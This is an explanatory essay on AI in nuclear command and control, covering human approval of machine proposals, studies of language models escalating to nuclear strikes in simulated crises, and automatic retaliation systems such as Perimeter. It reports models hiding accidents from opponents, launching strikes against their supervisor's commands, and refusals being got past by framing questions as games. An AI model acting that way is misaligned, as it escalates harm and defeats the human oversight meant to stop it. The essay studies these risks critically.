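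Scharre agrees that more time would be valuable, but he doubts that AI advice would give a president more usable time. A president unsure whether to trust the advice might spend the extra minutes arguing about the algorithm, while one who trusted it too much might stop thinking of other explanations. Scharre's main worry is that AI often fails in situations unlike its training data, and there is no data from a real nuclear war. A system could work well for years in peacetime, earn everyone's trust and then fail in the first real crisis.

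People have no experience of such an attack either, so the lack of data is a problem for human analysts too, as Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* notes. Scharre would reply that people can reason about a new situation, as Petrov did. But Petrov is only one case, and the reasoning of the Vincennes crew led them to shoot down an airliner. The lack of data is a good argument against relying on software alone, but a weaker one against letting it help people whose own judgement is also untested.

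Mineiro and Scharre agree more than their opposing sides suggest. Mineiro does not want generative AI to write nuclear response options, and thinks AI becomes less suitable as the decision to launch gets closer. Scharre rejects using AI to predict a surprise attack, but accepts AI that recognises a mobile missile launcher in a picture, because people can check the answer against known examples. He also accepts simple automated reminders. A basic automatic check might have caught the US Air Force's mistake in 2007, when it unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and nobody noticed that they were missing for 36 hours.

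It is also unclear how much nuclear command already uses AI. Mineiro says missile-warning systems already use AI to analyse sensor signals. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. They may simply define AI differently, since Mineiro uses a broad legal definition that covers many kinds of software.

### Lin's and Shanahan's conditions

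Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The more of them a use meets, the more sensible it is likely to be. The table applies them to one of his examples of a low-risk use, predicting when parts will fail, and to software that summarises a missile warning for a president.

| Condition | Predicting when missile parts will fail | Summarising a missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No |
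| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Only for parts of the task, such as analysing images |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| Testers can compare the output with a known right answer | Yes, because the part fails or it doesn't | Only for false alarms, since no real attack has happened |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, if engineers keep a fixed schedule for replacing parts | Only if staff still prepare their own briefing |
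| Something else can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, for example inspections | Only before launch, for example calls to the sensor stations |

A warning summary does badly on most of these conditions, and no design can make its consequences small. But a government could do better on the last two conditions by keeping a direct line to the sensor stations and a briefing that people prepare without the software.

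Shanahan's conditions concern what leaders know. He wants anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to disclose it. He also wants governments to trace how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could affect nuclear decisions, and to have teams try to deceive or break those systems. This work has to be done before a crisis, because leaders may not have time during one to ask which parts of a briefing came from a machine.

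Just telling a president that AI had written part of a briefing might not help much, because the president would still need to know what to do about it. A more useful label would list the original sources, what the software left out and how often it had been wrong in similar cases.

### What makes approval effective

For approval to be a real check, the person needs information that did not come from the machine. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who see only the program's own evidence might catch 5 of the errors, so 95 wrong strikes would go ahead. If they also had a new satellite photograph of every site, they might catch 80, and 20 wrong strikes would go ahead. In both cases, a person would have approved every strike that was carried out.

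They also need enough time to check each proposal. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do six in an hour, so a program that proposes 60 targets an hour needs ten reviewers. With fewer reviewers, unchecked proposals should wait, and none should go ahead just because the time for checking it has run out. This rule is harder to apply to a ship under missile attack, but it suits strikes on buildings, which can usually wait.

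Authority to refuse means that an operator can reject a proposal without needing permission or risking punishment for an honest mistake. In nuclear warning, an officer who can only pass on the software's score is not a check on it. To have equivalent authority, the officer needs to be able to report low confidence whatever the score, and the report needs to reach the president alongside the software's.

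Training should include cases where the machine is wrong. If trainees see only correct recommendations, they learn that agreeing is always right, much as the Patriot crews learned to trust their system. Trainees need to practise on the machine's typical errors and find out afterwards whether they caught them.

Commanders can detect some failures of human approval by counting how often operators overrule the machine. If later checks show that 10% of proposals were wrong but operators rejected only 1%, they missed at least nine errors in ten. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that operators are checking carefully, because they may be rejecting correct proposals. A better test is to plant known errors among the real proposals and count how many the operators catch, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from acting on the planted ones. Airports test their security staff this way, using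 software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

Nuclear warning crews could take a similar test in exercises if the test data were kept off the live system, which it was not in November 1979. The president and his advisers could also take the test, with one confidently worded but false summary placed among accurate ones.

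## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested the advice language models give by having them play governments in simulated crises. The models often threaten nuclear war and occasionally start one, but how often they do so depends heavily on the design of the exercise.

### How a language model plays a state

A language model only writes text, so researchers have to turn the text into decisions. They write a prompt that describes a country, its leader and a crisis, and lists the possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and names an action. A program works out the result, adds it to the prompt and requests the next move. Researchers usually repeat each game or question because the model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions.

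*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its rules. Eight copies of one model each played a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues ran the game ten times with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at first, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. Newer models have replaced all five, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

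### Payne's 21 games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 in total. Each game involved two imaginary states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army.

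On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, but the models saw only the descriptions.

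The table shows how often each model reached four levels of the ladder at least once in a game.

| Level | Lowest action at that level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | Nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | Target major cities and demand surrender | 64% | 29% | 36% |
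| Strategic war (1000) | Nuclear attack on the capital and cities | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 performances, with a model's game against a copy of itself counted as two, so Gemini's 7% is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told in the prompt that the enemy was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2's two cases were accidents. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he explains in the main text that it chose lower levels and the game raised them.

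One rule in the game was meant to imitate mistakes and technical failures. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

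No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The mildest action chosen was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of moves. The game's rules partly explain this pattern, which Payne finds alarming. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score, so a model that made concessions would have been playing badly.

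### What the 95% figure counts

The most repeated figure from Payne's study is that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. His paper gives 95% both as the share of games in which both sides reached at least nuclear signalling and as the share in which at least one side took an action at level 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The second figure represents 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling.

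The label "tactical nuclear use" is slightly misleading, because two of the actions above level 450 are threats. One is to target cities and demand surrender, and the other is to prepare a final strike. Payne reports three such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if all three were in different games and no strike followed, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still have included a nuclear strike. Some of these strikes may have been accidents, since Payne's totals include actions that the accident rule had raised to a higher level.

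The figure also counts games rather than decisions. Payne lists 28 moves at level 450 or above that came before a game's last turn. Even if both sides made such a move on the last turn of every game, that would add 42, for a total of 70 out of about 650 moves. The models therefore chose or accidentally reached this level in at most 11% of their moves, which is still a very high rate for weapons that no state has used in war since 1945.

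### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. In its six performances without a deadline, it reached the tactical level once and lost all four games against other models. In its eight performances with one, it reached that level every time and won six. The median of its highest actions rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and preparing a final strike).

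Payne suggests that OpenAI's training rewarded mild answers, which made GPT-5.2 slow to escalate but didn't rule escalation out. He acknowledges that nobody outside the company can confirm this. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while some of the deadline games involved the threat of an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the nuclear attack story, where no deadline was enforced. This supports his explanation, but he gives no numbers for those rounds. A better test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

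If deadlines have this effect, a model that seemed cautious in slow exercises could be dangerous during a missile warning, when a president has only minutes. But a deadline did not always lead to immediate escalation. In the scenario about an imminent attack, Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence might be wrong, as Petrov had suspected of his satellites, and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude escalated later in the game and won.

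### Advice on a single decision

Researchers can also ask a model for a single recommendation instead of having it play a full game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. The model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state. In the escalation scenarios, it had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

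Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers about escalation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) had already examined this problem in models' open-ended answers. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

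The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The pattern may also depend on which models are tested and what they are asked. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

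Changing the wording had a smaller effect. When the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The rates for the other five models did not change significantly.

The short list of options may have left out what the models would otherwise have advised. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all the topics in the benchmark, the models' alternatives often combined approaches, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 alternatives included anything nuclear.

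### The same decision in Japanese

The language a prompt is written in can change a model's decision far more than the added sentences did. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state, Alpha, on the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. By launching, Alpha would destroy Beta and win immediately, with no chance of retaliation. Alpha was losing badly in one version, level with Beta in another and far ahead in the third, where it would win without launching. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

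When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, the rates were similar, at 97% and 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead, 13% of the time compared with 53% in English. But it launched every time in French and Portuguese, so switching from English can also make a model more likely to launch.

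In another test of the version where Alpha was far ahead, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Without an instruction to reason in English, it launched in 40%, so just giving that instruction seems to have made it more likely to launch.

The Japanese answers mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often than the English ones, although the prompt mentioned neither. In the English runs alone, Claude Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words, compared with 11 of the other 17. This doesn't show that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model may have produced words that fitted a choice it was already likely to make.

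Five of the nine models showed no such effect. Four of them launched in nearly every run in every language, including GPT-5.2, which is the only exact model that all three of these 2026 studies tested. Its results show how much the task matters:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a contest of many turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached the tactical level in 64% of games |
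| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against a rival that could not retaliate | At least 93% of runs in every version |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and the studies used different settings. But they range from 2% to 93%, which is too wide a gap for any one of them to represent GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. In Touchent's game, the model was told that its leaders expected it to win, and launching guaranteed victory with no downside for Alpha, whereas the benchmark did not reward winning.

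### Whether escalation is built into the models

Early results led some researchers to warn against using language models in national security at all. Elbaum and Panter reply that users can reduce escalation with simple changes that need no technical training. They ran Rivera's game ten times for each change, using Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily because its makers had done less to prevent harmful answers.

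Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's words are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking an opponent cut it by 28%. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had been rare.

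These results are good evidence that the escalation in Rivera's game could be reduced, but weaker evidence that the changes would make a model safe. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less, and the test covered only one small model in one scenario. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have had an excellent score, even though its advice might have encouraged an attack.

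Lowering a model's temperature makes its most likely answer even more likely, whether or not that answer is peaceful. A temperature of *T* raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model has two possible answers, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the first rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, and the second falls to 6%. The lower temperature therefore makes a nuclear strike rarer if it is the less likely answer, but even more likely if it is already the more likely one, as it was for GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game.

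If a 50-word instruction can make a model less aggressive, another instruction could make it more aggressive. Users might do this by accident, for example by adding a deadline or telling the model to win. Training also affects how aggressive a model is. The model that escalated most in Rivera's study was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training based on people's ratings of its answers.

### Models compared with human experts

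These findings do not show that models are more aggressive than people, because Payne, Jensen and Touchent did not have people play the same games or answer the same questions. The Americans who chose nuclear strikes in surveys and the officials who avoided them in wargames faced different choices from the models.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared humans and models more directly. National security experts and teams of players simulated by language models played through the same crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, in separate games. Payne summarises the result as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive, but Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted by Touchent, say only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". They also found that changes to the scenario affected the models' responses.

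The game had no nuclear options, and the models tested are now out of date. Later studies have confirmed that small changes to a scenario can alter a model's choices, but they have not repeated the comparison with experts. It is therefore unknown whether current models would use nuclear weapons more readily than the people they might advise.

### What the games leave out

Models may behave differently when told they are playing a game. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore show what the models do once a user has got past that refusal. The results are still relevant to real use, because military staff could also describe a real plan as an exercise.

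The models may also be repeating the strategy books and fiction in their training data. Payne notes that much Cold War writing treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. His prompts also encouraged role-play. He calls Gemini "the madman" because it presented its unpredictability as a strategy, but the prompt had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic. According to its footnote, one passage he quotes as an example of Gemini's approach came from Claude playing that leader. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. This is good evidence that the roles did not cause the differences between the models, but the roles could still have made all three more aggressive.

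Payne suggests that the models may have moved readily from conventional to nuclear war because they lack fear. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model has no family or reputation to lose. But the human players in wargames are not in danger either. A real military system would also have different instructions, documents and software around the model, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system.

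### Advisers and autonomous deciders

When a model only gives advice, the main danger is that a leader sees one answer without knowing how easily it could have been different. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time when staff repeat the same question. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵) and could show the president only the answer he prefers. Staff should report how often each recommendation came up and whether it changed when they reworded the question. Even then, it would be better to use the model to suggest options to examine than to follow its recommendation.

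When a model decides alone, nobody can reject a bad answer, so small risks build up over many decisions. If a model had a 1% chance of choosing a nuclear strike at each decision, it would have about a 39% chance of choosing at least one over 50 independent decisions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If a person had to approve each strike and rejected nine in ten, the chance of a strike would fall to about 5%. The benefit would be smaller if the person usually deferred to the model.

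An order from a person might not be enough to stop such a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not prevent this. A government could reduce the risk by ensuring that the model cannot launch without a person. It would also need people to speak to the other side after an accident, since none of the models in Payne's games admitted to one.

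## Automatic retaliation and the pressure to launch early

A rule that only a person may launch nuclear weapons has a weakness, because an enemy can kill the people with that authority. Strategists call an attack on leaders and their command centres a "decapitation strike". A government that fears one has a reason to fire at the first warning, while someone is still alive to give the order.

The best strategic argument for letting machines retaliate starts from leaders' fear of being killed before they can respond to an attack. If retaliation is certain even after a country's leaders are dead, an attacker can't prevent it by killing them, so it has less reason to attack by surprise. The leaders also have less need to launch on a doubtful warning, because their country will still retaliate if they wait and are killed.

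### When launching looks better than waiting

Suppose a warning of an attack arrives and a leader must either launch or wait. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *V* the loss from waiting if it is real, and *C* the harm from launching if it is not. *V* covers only what the country loses by retaliating later, such as missiles destroyed in their silos or the ability to send a launch order. It excludes the cities that a real attack would destroy either way.

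The expected loss from waiting is *pV*, and from launching it is (1 − *p*)*C*. Launching therefore looks better only when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*).

If *C* is 9 and *V* is 1, the leader should launch only if more than 90% sure that the attack is real. If assured retaliation cuts *V* to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 99%. In the invented example of an alarm during a crisis, the chance of a real attack was 91%, so the leader would launch under the first threshold but wait under the second.

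The formula assumes that the leader estimates *p* correctly, cares only about expected losses and decides only once. In a real alarm, new evidence arrives every few minutes, which is another reason to wait. The formula also assumes that retaliation still has value after deterrence has failed. If a leader sees no point in killing millions of people in revenge, *V* is zero and no warning justifies a launch.

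A machine that sends the order after the leaders die does not protect the missiles. Suppose half of *V* comes from missiles that the attack would destroy and half from the danger of losing command. Even a perfect machine would then cut *V* only from 1 to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to just 95%.

The machine could also fire by mistake. If it does so in a share *m* of false alarms, waiting adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*mC*, and the threshold becomes *C*(1 − *m*) / (*C*(1 − *m*) + *V*). A small *m* hardly changes that threshold, but it can cancel the whole benefit of waiting. Suppose leaders become more than 90% sure of an attack in 10 of every 1,000 false alarms, and more than 99% sure in one. The machine prevents nine mistaken launches by persuading them to wait, but if it fires by mistake in 1% of the 1,000 alarms, it causes about ten. Engineers would have to show that its error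 rate was below about 0.9%, and there have been far too few serious alarms to test that.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system nicknamed the Dead Hand, to retaliate if the country's leaders were dead. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who designed it or served in the Soviet missile forces, and they disagree about how automatic it was. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, calls the system "partially automatic" and says it entered service in 1985.

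Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based his description on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed some of the main details. In his account, it works as follows:

1. During a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military headquarters, sends a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the bunker to act without further orders.
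2. Instruments there can detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If they detect both, the equipment puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their own crews.

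On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair says the first was a command rocket, which relayed an order from space to the second. This is good evidence that the relay worked. It shows much less about how the system would trigger the relay, because the General Staff had started the exercise and nobody had attacked Moscow.

According to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, the United States also had a very similar system of rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but it had no automatic trigger.

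IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a more cautious set of rules from a Wired article. If Perimeter detects a nuclear explosion but still has a link to the General Staff, it waits between 15 minutes and an hour. If there are no further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that officials are alive to give an order themselves. If the link is dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

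### Whether a person makes the final decision

Accounts of the duty crew differ. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else is automatic. The journalist David Hoffman describes three officers who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the Wired article, mentions a single man with a launch button. The crew provides meaningful human control only if it can choose whether to launch.

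*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said Russia had a fully automatic system that would be set off by a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure, without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it by accident, Korobushin replied that it was switched on only in a crisis.

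Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that it "was never realized". He said his superiors had approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same man who had said the trigger existed.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) shows that the other witnesses disagree too. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said it had deployed one for use in crises.

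Surikov is probably the more reliable witness, since he had no obvious reason to deny that his own design was built. Korobushin had a motive to make retaliation sound certain, because he cited the automatic system to argue that an American plan that included early attacks on Soviet leaders would have been futile. He may also have been describing Perimeter without mentioning its crew. Most, but not all, of the evidence fits a system that people switched on and that a duty crew could fire.

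If there was a crew, its judgement may have been a weak safeguard. Writing in Wired, Thompson (2009) imagines an officer alone in a bunker with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button".

That uncertainty makes retaliation less reliable, but it lowers the threshold in the launch formula only slightly. If the crew would fail to fire one time in five, *V* is 0.1 in four cases out of five and 1 in the fifth. The average is 0.28, which gives a threshold of 97%. A fully automatic system would raise it only to 99%. Most of the benefit comes from having some way to retaliate after the leaders are dead, and much less from removing the last person.

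### Whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which is odd for a deterrent. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Soviet leaders built it partly "to deter themselves". They could switch it on after a warning and wait, knowing that retaliation did not depend on an immediate decision. Depp and Scharre accept that Perimeter could in theory give leaders more time, but consider it dangerous.

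The explanation is reasonable, because automatic retaliation can deter only attackers who know about it, while a secret system can still reassure the leaders who control it. But Soviet officials kept most things secret, so their silence is weak evidence of what they intended.

Korobushin's account suggests that Soviet forces still prepared to launch quickly. He said radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warheads landed. The order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. The leaders could therefore take more than ten minutes to decide and still launch before the attack arrived. He said his service had prepared only for this kind of launch, which is hard to reconcile with Podvig's claim that Soviet plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first.

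Surikov went further and said that the basic Soviet plan was to strike before the enemy did, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond. If he was right, the fear of losing the ability to retaliate did create pressure to launch early, as the argument for Perimeter assumes. But Perimeter would have relieved only the fear of losing communications.

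Yeltsin did not launch during the Norwegian rocket alarm, when Perimeter had been in service for about ten years. No public evidence shows that Perimeter influenced him.

### How it could go wrong, and its present state

Perimeter would be most dangerous during a conventional war that had already damaged Russian communications. If one nuclear weapon then exploded near Moscow, the instruments would detect both the explosion and a lost connection to the General Staff. The leaders might still be alive and trying to keep the war limited. A fully automatic system would launch everything anyway, and a duty crew would have little information on which to decide otherwise. A rival that learned Russia had switched Perimeter on might also think Russia was preparing to attack.

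Russian officials have said that the system still works. Depp and Scharre cite a 2011 statement that it was "combat ready" and a 2018 one that it had been "improved". The 2018 statement came from Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, who also worried that too few missiles might survive a first strike for Perimeter to launch. Even Yarynich was not sure whether the crew still had a button, and nobody has independently confirmed what the improvements were, whether they reduced the crew's role or how often Russia switches the system on.

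In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev publicly invoked the Soviet-built Dead Hand as a threat during an online argument with President Trump. Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme form of certain retaliation, in which a computer was connected to bombs powerful enough to destroy the Earth. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set off the bombs, and nobody could stop it. According to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an extract in Air Force Magazine, Kahn invented the machine to ridicule the common belief that any nuclear war would automatically become all-out.

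Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, certain to work, convincing to the enemy, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. A doomsday machine could do well on most of this list, but nobody could control it. His main objection was that deterrence might fail anyway, and the machine would then kill far too many people without anyone having a chance to intervene.

Suppose an ordinary nuclear force leaves a 1% chance of a war that would kill 100 million people. A doomsday machine cuts the chance to 0.1%, but the war would kill all 8 billion people. Expected deaths rise from 1 million to 8 million, even though the machine is the better deterrent.

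Kahn also considered a version that would punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected one. Such a list could never be complete or perfectly clear, and a rival would be tempted to test its limits.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows what could happen if the machine worked as planned but responded to an attack that the American president never ordered. According to Slate, the film's Soviet machine sets off about 50 hydrogen bombs after any nuclear attack on Soviet soil. The Soviet leaders have not yet told anyone about it, so it cannot deter the American general who starts the attack.

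Perimeter is less extreme than either machine because it launches weapons at an enemy country and people have to switch it on. But the outcome may not be very different. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, argues in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that using even a fraction of the existing arsenals could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. If he is right, Kahn's objection applies to any system that would automatically fire a large arsenal.

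### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They expected stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons to shorten the warning of an attack, leaving a president perhaps six minutes to decide.

They considered three other responses before turning to AI:

- The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It would then have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before responding.
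- It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Lowther and McGiffin called this contrary to American values but preferable to destruction.
- It could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little warning as the United States did and would want to negotiate. One rival's refusal could turn this into an arms race.

Under their fourth option, the president would choose in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. AI would detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct it. This would let a president decide calmly over weeks, with advisers, instead of in the few confused minutes that the Nuclear Biscuit simulation recreated.

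But nobody would then judge whether the actual warning was genuine, and in the known false alarms that judgement prevented a launch. Lowther and McGiffin say their system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat itself. In most accounts, Perimeter responds only after nuclear explosions and loss of contact. The American system could respond while the missiles were still in the air, so it would automate launch on warning rather than make it unnecessary. The argument that assured retaliation lets leaders wait therefore does not support this system.

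Their conclusions were more tentative than their title. They admitted that AI could not learn from repeated nuclear wars the way it had learned from games of Go, that it might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that building the system was not their main concern. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) nevertheless summarised the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button".

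O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the threat had changed little. He pointed out that a hypersonic glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile, which gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, could destroy a port but could not get near the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines could launch cruise missiles at Washington with little warning, but they had been able to do so for decades. This last point is less reassuring than the others because the danger to the president remains.

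O'Brien's objection to the software is more convincing. Every piece on a Go board is visible, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and then start destroying them. Software that treated missing data as a sign of attack could start a nuclear war by mistake. If its designers made it ignore missing data, it might also miss a real attack, and would have no clear advantage over the people it replaced.

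### Ways to assure retaliation while keeping people

O'Brien listed cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air. Depp and Scharre also prefer strengthening the ability to strike back over letting an algorithm retaliate. These and other methods differ in who would decide to retaliate and how they could fail.

| Method | Who makes the final decision | Main weakness |
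|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic trigger | Nobody | Misleading sensor readings could start a war |
| Perimeter with a duty crew | A few officers in a bunker | They have little information and probably little time |
| Submarines under normal orders | The president or a successor | The order may not reach them |
| Letters of last resort | A submarine commander, following written instructions | The commander could misread a loss of contact |
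| Delegated authority | Senior officers outside the capital | More people are able to start a nuclear war |
| Stronger communications | Any surviving leader with authority | They are useless if no such leader survives |

Submarines hidden at sea reduce *V* the most. They carry more than half of the United States' deployed nuclear warheads, so if the country waited, it would lose its silo missiles but could still destroy an attacker. A country that accepted this loss would have no reason to launch in the first half hour. However, submarine crews still need an order to fire, which an attacker could try to prevent with a decapitation strike.

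Britain deals with this problem through letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes instructions by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, who keep the letters in a safe. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The instructions are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the decision to the commander.

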